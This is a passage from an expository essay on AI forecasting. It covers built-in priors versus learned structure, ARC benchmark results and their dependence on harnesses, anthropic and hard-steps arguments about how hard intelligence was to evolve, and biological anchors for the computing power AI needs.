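*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applies a genomic bottleneck to networks that gain new modules as their tasks become harder. In one task, the network tracks whether its most recent inputs contain an odd or even number of ones. With ordinary training, the weights of the newest modules were less compressible than those of older ones. When a genome network generated the weights, they stayed about equally simple in every module. The generated weights also stayed about equally simple across modules in a second task, even though ordinary training produced more complicated weights on that task. The result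 supports the idea that a bottleneck keeps wiring simple, but simple wiring is an advantage only if it performs well.

### Teaching a network a prior

Designers can also write down the assumptions they want and train them into a network. In 2025, Tom McCoy and Thomas Griffiths did this with a Bayesian prior that assigned probabilities to artificial languages made of abstract symbols. The prior favoured languages that could be described with a few simple operations, such as repeating a pattern or nesting one pattern inside another.

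They drew many languages from this prior and had a network learn each one from a small sample. After each attempt, they adjusted the network's starting weights so that it would learn the next language better, and in the end these weights contained the prior. This is called "meta-learning" because the adjustments improve the network's ability to learn rather than teach it any one language.

The network then learned new artificial languages from small samples about as well as a Bayesian program that used the prior directly. A network with the same architecture but ordinary starting weights needed far more examples. The Bayesian program can take days to learn one language, while the network needs minutes at most.

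McCoy and Griffiths also trained both networks on several million words of English that adults had spoken to children. The network with the prior did slightly better. It could learn English because its prior was soft, meaning that training could change all of its starting weights. A program restricted to the languages in the original list could not have described English well.

Michael Hu and colleagues tested a similar idea on a larger scale in 2025. They trained a language model with a billion weights first on artificial languages, then on ordinary text. It needed 33% less text to reach the same accuracy as a model trained on ordinary text alone. However, the model is small by current standards, and the result doesn't show how much of this reduction would remain with thousands of times as much text.

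### When more data removes the advantage

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, is a well-known case of a machine doing better without human knowledge. The earlier program AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned partly from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day.

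AlphaGo Zero started without knowledge of how to play well, but it knew the rules, used convolution to process the board, and explored possible moves with a tree search that people had designed. Marcus therefore used the program as evidence for innate structure.

Later programs dropped more built-in knowledge. AlphaGo Zero's designers had used the fact that a Go position means the same thing when rotated or reflected, which gave it eight versions of every position. Its successor, AlphaZero, did not use these symmetries because it was also designed to play chess, which lacks them. It still won 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. In 2019, MuZero learned its own model of what each move leads to and matched AlphaZero at Go and chess without access to the rules during its search. All three programs still used tree search.

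#### Images

Convolution builds in the assumption that the same pattern can appear anywhere in an image. A three-by-three-pixel filter has nine weights, which it reuses at every position. A layer that instead connected each of 784 pixels to each of 784 units would need 614,656 weights, and it would have to learn what an edge looks like separately in each place.

In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, which have to learn from data most of the regularities built into convolutional networks. When they trained both on 1.3 million images, the transformers scored a few percentage points lower. When they instead began training with about 300 million images, the best transformer reached 88.6% on a standard test and the best convolutional network reached 87.5%. The transformer also took less computing power to train.

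This result fits Sutton's account well, but it doesn't show that convolution became a handicap. In 2023, Samuel Smith, Andrew Brock and colleagues trained convolutional networks on a still larger collection, with computing budgets like those used for transformers, and got similar scores. Part of the earlier gap may therefore have come from differences in the care and computing power each design received. With enough data, the choice between convolutional networks and transformers matters little for this task.

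#### Symmetry in physics

Some assumptions are exactly true. For example, the laws that govern colliding objects don't depend on which way the whole scene faces, so rotating the scene should rotate the prediction by the same amount. A network that guarantees this for every input is called "equivariant". Designers can instead train an ordinary network on many rotated copies of each example and let it learn the rule.

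In 2024, Johann Brehmer and colleagues compared equivariant networks with ordinary ones on simulations of interacting solid objects. The equivariant networks learned more from limited data, but ordinary networks caught up if they trained long enough on rotated copies of the data. With computing power limited, the equivariant networks did better at every amount of computation tested. This counts against the idea that built-in structure always loses its value as computation grows, though the evidence covers only one simulated problem.

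Designers sometimes leave out even an exact symmetry. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had built-in rules for handling rotations. AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, generates structures with a network that has no such rules and is trained on randomly rotated examples. It also covers many more kinds of molecules. A general design can be easier to extend and run efficiently, and these benefits may outweigh the need for more training data.

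#### The trade-off

A built-in assumption saves data by ruling out possibilities that the learner would otherwise have to test. If it rules out the right answer, more data can't fix the mistake. Invented figures show how this works. Suppose that after n examples, a flexible learner has an error rate of 100/n, while a learner with built-in structure has

0.04 + 10/n

The 0.04 is the error from an assumption that is only roughly true. With 1,000 examples, the structured learner is wrong 5% of the time and the flexible one 10%. Their error rates are equal at 2,250 examples. With 10,000, the flexible learner is wrong only 1% of the time, while the structured one is still wrong just over 4% of the time.

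If the assumption is exactly true, the 0.04 disappears. The structured learner then always needs a tenth as much data for the same accuracy, though this matters less when data are plentiful. Convolution and rotation are close to this case, unlike rules about how experts play Go. A soft prior, such as McCoy and Griffiths' starting weights, avoids much of the risk because data can override it, but it guarantees less.

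### ARC and the need for core knowledge

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet designed a test called ARC around the idea that people start with core knowledge of the kind Spelke described. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The tasks require some understanding of objects, goals, counting and simple geometry, but no language or schooling. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. He argued that a fair comparison of systems must account for what each one knew beforehand and how much practice it had.

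Many researchers expected a program to need these assumptions built in to do well. The winning program in the first competition, in 2020, used more than a hundred hand-written grid operations and searched for combinations that fitted the examples. It solved about a fifth of the hidden tasks. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length, scored 75.7%. OpenAI had included some of ARC's public tasks in its training, but nobody had given it a list of grid operations.

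ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, followed in 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two to ten members of the public attempted each task and at least two solved it. People can therefore solve each task without special training, though a typical person may not be able to solve them all. The top score in the 2025 competition, which limited computing power, was 24%. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% without those limits.

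Small networks still benefit from hand-chosen assumptions. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (2025), which has only 7 million weights and trained on no text, scored 45% on the original ARC and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Its training data included rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of the puzzle grids, so that the network would learn that these changes should not affect the rule. It needed these built-in assumptions because it had far less data than a large language model.

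#### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the games rely only on core knowledge, and humans can solve all of them. The foundation tested about 500 people to find out how many actions each level normally takes. A system scores higher if it completes more and uses fewer actions.

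Scores also depend on the "harness", the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model can retain between moves. ARC Prize now reports scores for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense long histories.

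| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at the March 2026 launch | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Scores show progress between models only when they are compared within one column. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many news stories, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. With its reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 percentage points more than in the Standard harness at its highest reasoning setting. Better memory had also raised Sol's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a threefold gain from retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history.

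The first perfect score came in November 2026. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that ARC Prize confirmed 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The article doesn't name a harness, so the gain over the earlier Astra could be 37 points or a tenth of a point. The new model scored the same as the old one on a separate index of coding ability.

#### Are hand-built priors necessary?

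These scores are strong evidence that a machine can solve tasks that depend on core knowledge without engineers writing that knowledge in by hand. Astra had no list of objects or rules for the hidden games. At its highest setting in the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that machines able to solve the games would still need more exploration than people.

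Engineers did build in memory, and it made a large difference. But preserving earlier reasoning is a general mechanism that builds in no knowledge of space or objects. It's closer to Hotz's directory for a hippocampus than to Marcus's list of things a learner should be able to represent.

Astra also made structure for itself. It developed a compact shorthand in its notes for positions, rules and plans. In another setup, where it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze game, then added others for combat and predicting guards' movements. This comes close to what Sutton hoped for, a system that discovers useful structure instead of receiving it from its designers.

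Weaker models may still need more help. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize to The Duck, an entry by Tufa Labs in which a small language model plays by writing and running Python code. Tufa Labs supplied software that turns the state of the game into variables the code can use, so the model doesn't have to work out a format itself.

The result also doesn't show how much experience a system needs to learn core knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes in each game but not the data it trained on beforehand. Keeping the test games hidden prevents a model from memorizing the answers, but it can still practise on similar games. Judging by Astra's scores, a designer with huge amounts of data probably doesn't need hand-built priors for games like these, but the scores don't show whether a designer with only a few hours of recordings from a robot or a child could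 do without them.

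## Does evolution's success show that intelligence is easy to find?

People had to find the architectures and training methods behind systems such as Astra, and nobody knows how much more searching it will take to build a human-level machine. Evolution produced the human brain without planning. Some writers conclude from this that engineers, who can plan, should find a comparable design before long.

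The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that animal intelligence should give engineers confidence that machine intelligence is possible, just as birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people built aircraft. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that since evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without miracles, people can probably build human-level AI fairly soon.

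### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom break the argument into steps to see which of them need support. Their more general version, the "argument from problem difficulty", runs as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then producing it is not hard for evolution.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, then building human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
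4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

They accept the first step and are willing to grant the fourth. The third needs outside support, such as evidence that engineers are good at inventing new methods. But anyone confident enough in engineers' ability to do this doesn't need evolution as evidence, because engineers that capable could solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution.

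Engineers do have some advantages over evolution. They can select for intelligence alone and give their candidates a series of gradually harder tests. In nature, a lot of selection acts on other traits, such as resistance to parasites. A larger brain also uses more energy and may take longer to mature, and these drawbacks can outweigh the benefits of clever behaviour. On the other hand, evolution ran far more trials than any engineer can.

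The other version, the "argument from evolutionary algorithms", keeps the first two steps and adds that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat evolution's search. Shulman and Bostrom doubt this because they estimate that computers would still be too slow for a straightforward repetition after another century of steady hardware progress.

Both versions need step 2, which is easy to accept without noticing. Evolution produced intelligence on Earth, but that may have taken extraordinary luck.

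### Why our own existence may prove little

Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In the easy case, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level intelligence, and most planets with life eventually have intelligent inhabitants. In the hard case, workable designs are rare and there is no such path, so intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life.

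Whether intelligence evolves easily or only rarely, everyone who wonders how it evolved lives on a planet where it did. Planets where it never evolved have no observers. This is an **observation selection effect**, a bias that arises because evidence can be collected only where observers exist. Similarly, lottery winners who talk only to other winners can't tell from their wins whether the odds were one in ten or one in ten million.

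The hard case does require a vast universe. The observable universe contains about 10^24 stars, so an event with odds of one in 10^1000 per star would almost certainly never happen in it. But if the whole universe is large enough, or infinite, the event will happen somewhere, and the beings it leads to will look back on an unbroken series of successes.

### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

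Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this effect. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading rules with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or 1,000 if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room and knows how the experiment works. You are one of these people, and you then learn that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

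Under the **Self-Sampling Assumption** (SSA), you reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who actually exist in some "reference class", such as all humans. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, because everyone in either world would be in your position. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in the first ten rooms. If it landed tails, the chance was 10 in 1,000. The probability of heads is therefore

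1 / (1 + 1/100) = 100/101

The **Self-Indication Assumption** (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence for worlds with many observers. You multiply the probability of each world by the number of people in your position and then rescale. Before you learn your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it would put 100 times as many people in your position. After you learn the number, heads and tails are equally likely.

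| Rule | Probability of heads before learning the room number | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The room number favours heads by a factor of 100 under both rules. The rules differ only in how much weight they give to the fact that you exist at all. The argument from evolution starts from this kind of fact.

Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence is no evidence about whether intelligence is easy to evolve, because all members of the class come from planets where it evolved, however rare those planets are. Under SIA, our existence multiplies the odds in favor of the easy case by about 10^1000, because that case would produce about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us. Even if all other evidence made the hard case a trillion trillion times as probable as the easy one, the easy case would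 still end up about 10^976 times as probable as the hard one.

Even under SIA, our observations count against the easiest possible evolution. If intelligence always arose quickly, few observers would find, as we do, that it took 4.5 billion years. If it were also common, aliens might have settled Earth before humans could evolve, unless something usually stops civilizations from spreading. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not nearly as rare as in the hard case.

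Many people think SIA proves too much, because it requires anyone who gives even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like us to become certain that there are, whatever astronomers find. Some defenders accept this conclusion. SSA avoids it, but SSA's results depend on the choice of reference class. In the coin example, if the class contains only people who know they are in the first ten rooms, learning the room number makes no difference. SIA gives the same answer for any class that includes everyone in your position.

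Neither rule is generally accepted. A forecaster who accepts SIA can grant step 2 almost immediately, while one who prefers SSA has to look for evidence that isn't distorted by the selection effect.

### Intelligence outside the human line

We have better evidence that flight is easy to evolve than that human intelligence is, because birds, bats and insects evolved flight separately and our existence didn't require any of them to fly. Shulman and Bostrom make the same point with echolocation. If echolocation exists either on 1% of planets with observers or on all of them, and both possibilities seem equally likely at first, then finding it on Earth makes the second 100 times as likely as the first, even under the self-sampling assumption (SSA).

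The selection effect guarantees only that everything necessary for human intelligence evolved at least once among our ancestors, not that any of it evolved twice or in animals outside our line. Cases of **convergent evolution**, in which separate lines evolve similar abilities, are therefore evidence that those abilities are not extremely hard to evolve.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories, visual signals and tool use. The line that led to crows and ravens split from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense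 of number and can recognize themselves in a mirror.

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, show how to measure the value of a second occurrence. If a change takes β years on average, the chance that it happens at least once more in τ years is

1 − e^(−τ/β)

With 500 million years available, a change that takes 500 million years on average has a 63% chance of happening again, compared with 0.05% for one that takes a trillion years. Seeing a change happen again therefore favours the faster rate by a factor of more than 1,000.

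#### How similar are bird and mammal brains?

Clever behaviour doesn't show that an animal's brain works in a way that could grow into human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare such behaviour to that of chess programs, which beat people at chess but were no use for most other tasks. If a crow's brain is similarly limited, we can infer little about our evolution from the crow's.

Some birds have as many forebrain neurons as some primates with much larger brains. In 2016, Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons in 28 bird species. Parrots and songbirds (including corvids) had on average about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Parrots and corvids also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the forebrain. A macaw's brain is about the size of a walnut and a macaque's is about the size of a lemon, yet the macaw has more forebrain neurons.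 Evolution has therefore produced forebrains with more than a billion neurons in both birds and mammals, although birds have no layered cortex like that of mammals.

Two studies published in *Science* in 2025 examined how these forebrains develop. Fernando García-Moreno's group followed new neurons in the embryos of chickens, geckos and mice. Birds and mammals have similar circuits for processing sensory information, but the neurons that form them arise at different times and in different places, so the group concluded that the circuits evolved separately. Bastienne Zaremba, Henrik Kaessmann and colleagues compared gene activity in chicken forebrain cells with that in the forebrain cells of other animals. Inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of other neurons, had changed little since the animals' common ancestor, while many excitatory neurons had changed a lot.

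Evolution thus seems to have found this kind of wiring at least twice, but it started with some of the same components both times.

#### What convergence can't rule out

The components that different lineages share could be the hard part to evolve. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had. Similarly, the wormlike ancestor of humans and octopuses may have had some unnoticed feature that took extraordinary luck to evolve and later made large brains possible. It certainly had neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once. If neurons are hard to evolve, engineers whose simplified versions leave out something important might still have trouble.

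Slides by Shulman, hosted by the AI research institute MIRI, list three possible explanations for why octopuses, crows and elephants are all clever. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve. The last part of the path, from the intelligence of a crow or chimpanzee to that of a human, may be hard. Or the brain of these animals' common ancestor may have been unusually easy to extend, in which case we see it on Earth only because of a selection effect.

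No other living species has human-level intelligence, which seems to suggest that the last part of its evolution was hard. But the first species to build a technological civilization may prevent any other from doing so. Humans have caused mass extinctions and occupy the niche another toolmaker would need. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) add that biologists have struggled to find any human mental ability without a precursor in other animals. They suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among our extinct relatives, such as the Neanderthals.

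Convergence therefore makes it less likely that evolution needed great luck to get from the first nervous systems to brains like those of crows. It isn't evidence about how much luck was needed for neurons to arise in the first place, or for human intelligence to evolve.

### What the timing of evolution can show

The physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983 that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. This seemed an odd coincidence, because the chemistry and selection that drive evolution have nothing to do with how quickly a star burns its fuel. He might have expected one process to take thousands or millions of times as long as the other.

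Carter considered how long evolution would take on average to produce intelligent observers. If this time were far shorter than the Sun's life, observers should have appeared on Earth much earlier. The two times could be about equal, but only by chance. If the average time were far longer, most planets would never have observers, and the few that did would usually get them late, because an unlikely event is more likely to happen over a long period. Carter thought this last explanation was the most plausible.

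He suggested that evolution had to pass through one or more **hard steps**. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, defines these as steps that are unlikely to happen in the time available. Easy steps don't affect the calculation much because they happen soon after they become possible.

#### How many hard steps?

Suppose that n hard steps must happen in order, each with a small constant chance per year, λ. The chance that all of them have happened by time t is roughly

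(λt)^n / n!

If we consider only planets where they finish before the planet becomes uninhabitable at time T, the share that finish by time t is

[(λt)^n / n!] / [(λT)^n / n!] = (t/T)^n

The step rate λ cancels out, so we can learn about the number of hard steps from their timing, but not how hard they are. On average, the n steps divide the habitable period T into n + 1 equal parts, so T/(n + 1) remains after the last step.

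Carter at first assumed that Earth would remain habitable for another five billion years, which suggested only one or two hard steps. Climate models have since shortened that estimate. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* gives about four billion years for intelligence to emerge and about one billion more before the brightening Sun makes complex life impossible. If 1.1 billion of 5.5 billion habitable years remain, the average formula suggests four steps.

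If the assumptions about timing are right, the same figures make it unlikely that evolution on Earth depended on a large number of hard steps. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21% of planets with intelligent life would have produced it as early as Earth did, since (4.4/5.5)^7 = 0.21. With 20 steps the share is about 1%, and with 100 it is about two in ten billion.

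Hanson uses locks to explain why the difficulty of the steps remains hidden. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about successes. Without a time limit, the locks would take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In one successful attempt, the times were about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easiest locks took much less time than the others, but the other three took about equally long. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in a typical success.

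Shulman and Bostrom use the model to look for hard steps in recent human evolution. They conclude that at most one is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our line separated from that of chimpanzees. Suppose there were five, the last of which completed human intelligence. The other four would fall at random times in the preceding 4.4 billion years, so the chance that any of them falls in the last six million is only about

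4 × 0.006 / 4.4 = 0.5%

This is encouraging for engineers who already have a machine as capable as a chimpanzee, but one step could still be arbitrarily hard.

The model can also miss some kinds of bad luck. Suppose nervous systems arise easily but most designs can't grow into human-level brains. If the first design to appear takes over and keeps better ones out, most planets will never evolve human-level intelligence, but this won't affect when it appears on the planets that do. Engineers can also get stuck with a poor design, but they can abandon it and start again.

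#### Even spacing and its limits

Because hard steps should be about equally far apart on average, researchers have looked for evenly spaced events in the history of life. Mills and colleagues collected the most popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes), multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. The average gap is 0.84 billion years. The shortest gaps are 0.5 to 0.6 billion years and the longest are 1.1 to 1.4 billion.

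This regularity is weaker evidence than it looks, because equal averages don't imply equal gaps on any one planet. If five steps fall at random in 5.5 billion years, the shortest of the six intervals they create is about 0.15 billion years on average, and the longest is about 2.2 billion. The candidate steps are therefore spaced more evenly than the model would usually produce. Researchers also chose them from many possible events, and their lists differ a lot. John Barrow and Frank Tipler, for example, proposed ten hard steps in 1986.

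#### How rare could intelligent life be?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the dates of evolutionary changes to estimate how long each one would take on average. They corrected for the selection effect by dividing the probability of the observed dates by the probability that all the changes would happen while Earth is habitable.

A single change shows how this works. Suppose it happened after four billion years out of an available five billion. The corrected probability of that date, per billion years, is

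[(1/β) × e^(−4/β)] / [1 − e^(−5/β)]

where β is the average waiting time in billions of years. For β = 0.1 this is 4 × 10^−17, so we can rule out such a fast change. For β = 1 it is 0.018. For β = 1,000 it is 0.20, and for β = 1,000,000 it is still 0.20. The date counts against fast changes but can't distinguish slow ones from extremely slow ones.

The result for the slow changes therefore depends on prior beliefs. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues gave equal weight to each order of magnitude between the time a bacterium takes to divide and 10^19 years. The table shows the resulting weights on different chances of all the changes happening on a planet like Earth. The second column gives the weights before they took the dates into account.

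| Changes included | Prior weight on a chance above 1% | Weight after using the dates: above 1% | Above 1 in 10^12 | Above 1 in 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 25% | 68% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 5.9% | 30% |
| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% | 1.4% | 11% |

With all four changes, the model puts 89% of its weight on odds worse than one in 10^24, which would probably leave us alone in the visible universe. But much of this comes from the upper limit of 10^19 years on the average time a change can take. With a limit of about 40 billion years, the three-change model puts 10% of its weight on a chance above 10%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a low limit unrealistic, because a change that needs many particular things to happen together could take almost any length of time.

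They think language could be such a case. Some linguists believe it depends on a single operation that combines two items into a new unit, which can then be combined with others. If this ability required specific genetic variants that were useless separately, it might have arisen only because they came together by luck. Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom, among others, argue that language evolved gradually because each improvement was useful, in which case it would not have needed a rare combination.

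Even if intelligent life is rare, AI may not be hard to build. The hard evolutionary changes may have been the origin of life or of eukaryotes, which engineers don't need to repeat. Only changes in the design of brains matter for AI, and we can't tell from the dates alone which change was hard.

#### Was Earth simply not ready?

Carter could think of no particular reason why intelligence would arrive late if it were easy to evolve. Mills and colleagues suggest that it may have arrived late because Earth was unsuitable for humans until recently. The atmosphere had almost no oxygen for roughly the first half of Earth's history. People need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere didn't reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago. Humans could therefore have lived on Earth for only the last 9% of its history. Lighting and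 maintaining a fire in the open requires even more oxygen, about 88% of today's level.

Eukaryotes and animals, two other candidates, also needed oxygen and may have had to wait for it. The amounts they needed are uncertain, and researchers disagree about whether a shortage delayed the first animals. If each step happened soon after conditions allowed it, the long gaps between steps reflect slow changes in the planet rather than improbable events in evolution.

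The candidates also seem improbable because each appears to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for this. One is that evidence of earlier occurrences may have disappeared. For example, a species of amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, acquired its own photosynthetic structures from bacteria about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants did. Only three such species are known. If these species had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know of this second occurrence.

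The first success may also prevent later ones. Two groups of bacteria evolved to use light for energy, each with different pigments, and each group may have kept similar newcomers from becoming established. Some changes destroy the conditions they depended on. For example, photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which removed the kind of atmosphere in which life began.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a model in which oxygen levels kept land vertebrates from evolving until 800 million years ago, and intelligence could evolve only after land vertebrates existed. This made fast rates much more probable, but more than 60% of the probability remained on rates that give intelligent life a chance below one in 10^12. Here too, the shorter waiting times fit fast evolution well but don't rule out extreme luck, so the prior still matters.

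Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-step model. The rise of oxygen might have been improbable, although some models suggest that it would eventually have happened once photosynthesis had evolved. Telescopes could help settle the question by looking for signs of oxygen on older Earth-like planets. If there are no hard steps, these signs should be common. If they are rare even though simple life is common, photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen was probably hard.

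The oxygen explanation is encouraging for building intelligent machines. If a lack of breathable air delayed the evolution of intelligence, that delay shouldn't count as time spent searching for a good brain, and computers wouldn't face it.

### Could one part of the brain be almost impossible to find?

A blog post by a writer called Squark, *Computation complexity of AGI design*, argues that human intelligence depends on a component that evolution found only through enormous luck. The argument uses **Levin complexity**, which resembles description length but also counts running time. If a program p has length L(p) in bits and takes T(p) steps to produce an object, the object's Levin complexity is the smallest value of

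L(p) + log2 T(p)

over all programs that produce it. A program of 1,000 bits that runs for 2^50 steps would give a value of 1,050. Trying every program of that length for that long would take 2^1000 × 2^50 = 2^1050 steps, so Levin complexity indicates how much work a blind search would need. Blind guessing could not have found the human genome, but Squark suspects that no faster method exists for finding the crucial part of human intelligence.

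Squark compares designing a general intelligence to solving the hardest problems in the class NP. A computer can check a proposed answer to one of these problems quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to find an answer in every case. A fast method for any one of them could be used to solve all the others quickly. A general intelligence would also be a single tool for solving many different problems, so Squark conjectures that finding one is similarly hard, and that the difficulty grows exponentially with the length of the program. The conjecture is about designing the program, not running it, since human brains run quickly enough.

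#### The easy and hard modules

Squark then has to explain why evolution succeeded and why human intelligence seems to have developed so quickly at the end. Squark proposes a scenario in which intelligence has two modules. Ordinary selection can improve the easy module, E. The hard module, H, contains most of the Levin complexity.

1. An early version of E evolves together with h, a crude substitute for H that works only on a narrow range of problems.
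2. H appears by sheer luck in an ancestor resembling a chimpanzee.
3. E connects to H instead of h.
4. Ordinary selection quickly improves E to take advantage of H, which produces modern humans.

This fits the timing argument, which allows one hard step near the end. Squark adds that the scenario would be less plausible if another necessary feature had evolved only shortly before H, because a long wait for H would then be unlikely. The best candidate for such a feature is hands, which Squark dates to about 100 million years ago and considers early enough, given the roughly 600 million years before Earth loses its trees.

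If the scenario is right, engineers can't expect to design H themselves. They would have to copy it from the human brain and could improve only E. Step 3 of Shulman and Bostrom's argument would matter little, because step 2 would be false.

#### Objections in the comments

Several readers rejected the comparison with NP. A problem can be hard in the worst case and still have good approximate solutions. For example, simple methods can find a travelling salesman a short enough route through hundreds of cities, even if it isn't the shortest. Evolution likewise needed only a brain that worked well, not the best one possible. Squark replied that complexity theory also covers approximate solutions and average cases, and that some problems remain hard even then. This shows only that intelligence could be such a problem.

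Another reader objected to the logarithm in Levin complexity. A search lasting 2^100 years would add only about 160 bits to the total, while a program's length can easily be thousands of bits. Levin complexity therefore depends mostly on length, and may be a poor measure of how hard a search is when intermediate results can guide it. Natural selection has such guidance if partial versions of H are useful, and Squark gives no direct evidence that they aren't.

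Commenters also pointed to clever birds, dolphins and octopuses, which leave a fairly narrow gap in which H could have appeared. One added that if the path from worm to chimpanzee was easy and the path from chimpanzee to human hard, machines should have matched chimpanzees first. Instead, computers already played chess and planned deliveries better than people, but couldn't recognize objects in a jungle or move through it as a wolf can. Squark answered that those programs were narrow and failed at creative work such as proving theorems. Squark was also more confident that a hard step existed than that it came between chimpanzees and humans.

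Later results count against that answer. Language models have since proved new theorems, and Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions, although nobody had copied H from a brain. A defender of the scenario could reply that language models may have picked up much of what H does by learning from text that people wrote using H. H would then be far easier to copy than Squark expected, since engineers would not need to take a brain apart.

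## Do brains and evolution bound the computing power that AI needs?

Even if engineers can find a design for human-level intelligence without copying a brain, they would still need enough computing power to search for it and to run it. Forecasters estimate both amounts using **biological anchors**, which are quantities from biology used to approximate what human-level AI needs. The three main ones are the computation a brain does in a second, the computation it does while a child grows up, and the computation all nervous systems have done since they first evolved.

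### The speed of one brain

Neurons don't do arithmetic, so nobody can simply count a brain's FLOP. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, asked instead how fast a computer would have to be to do tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. His main method starts from synapses, the connections between neurons. A human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 of them, and each passes on a signal roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effects of one signal, the lowest and highest totals are

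10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP per second

10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP per second

Carlsmith thinks that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. Physics suggests a ceiling not far above 10^21. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

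Computers that perform 10^15 FLOP per second are no longer unusual. The supercomputer Roadrunner reached that speed in 2008, and a single Nvidia H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, is about as fast at low precision. In 1988, Moravec estimated that 10^13 operations per second would be enough for human-level machines, which he expected by 2010. Computers were fast enough by then to meet his estimate, but none had reached human level. The basic objection to such forecasts, given in a blog post that Open Philanthropy published with Carlsmith's report, is that somebody also has to create the software, which may be very hard.

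The speed of a brain is therefore a plausible limit on the hardware needed to run a human-level system, but we can't use it to predict when such a system will exist.

### The computation in one lifetime

Modern AI systems get most of their abilities from training, so forecasters also compare training compute with the computation a brain does as it grows up. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, performs

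10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

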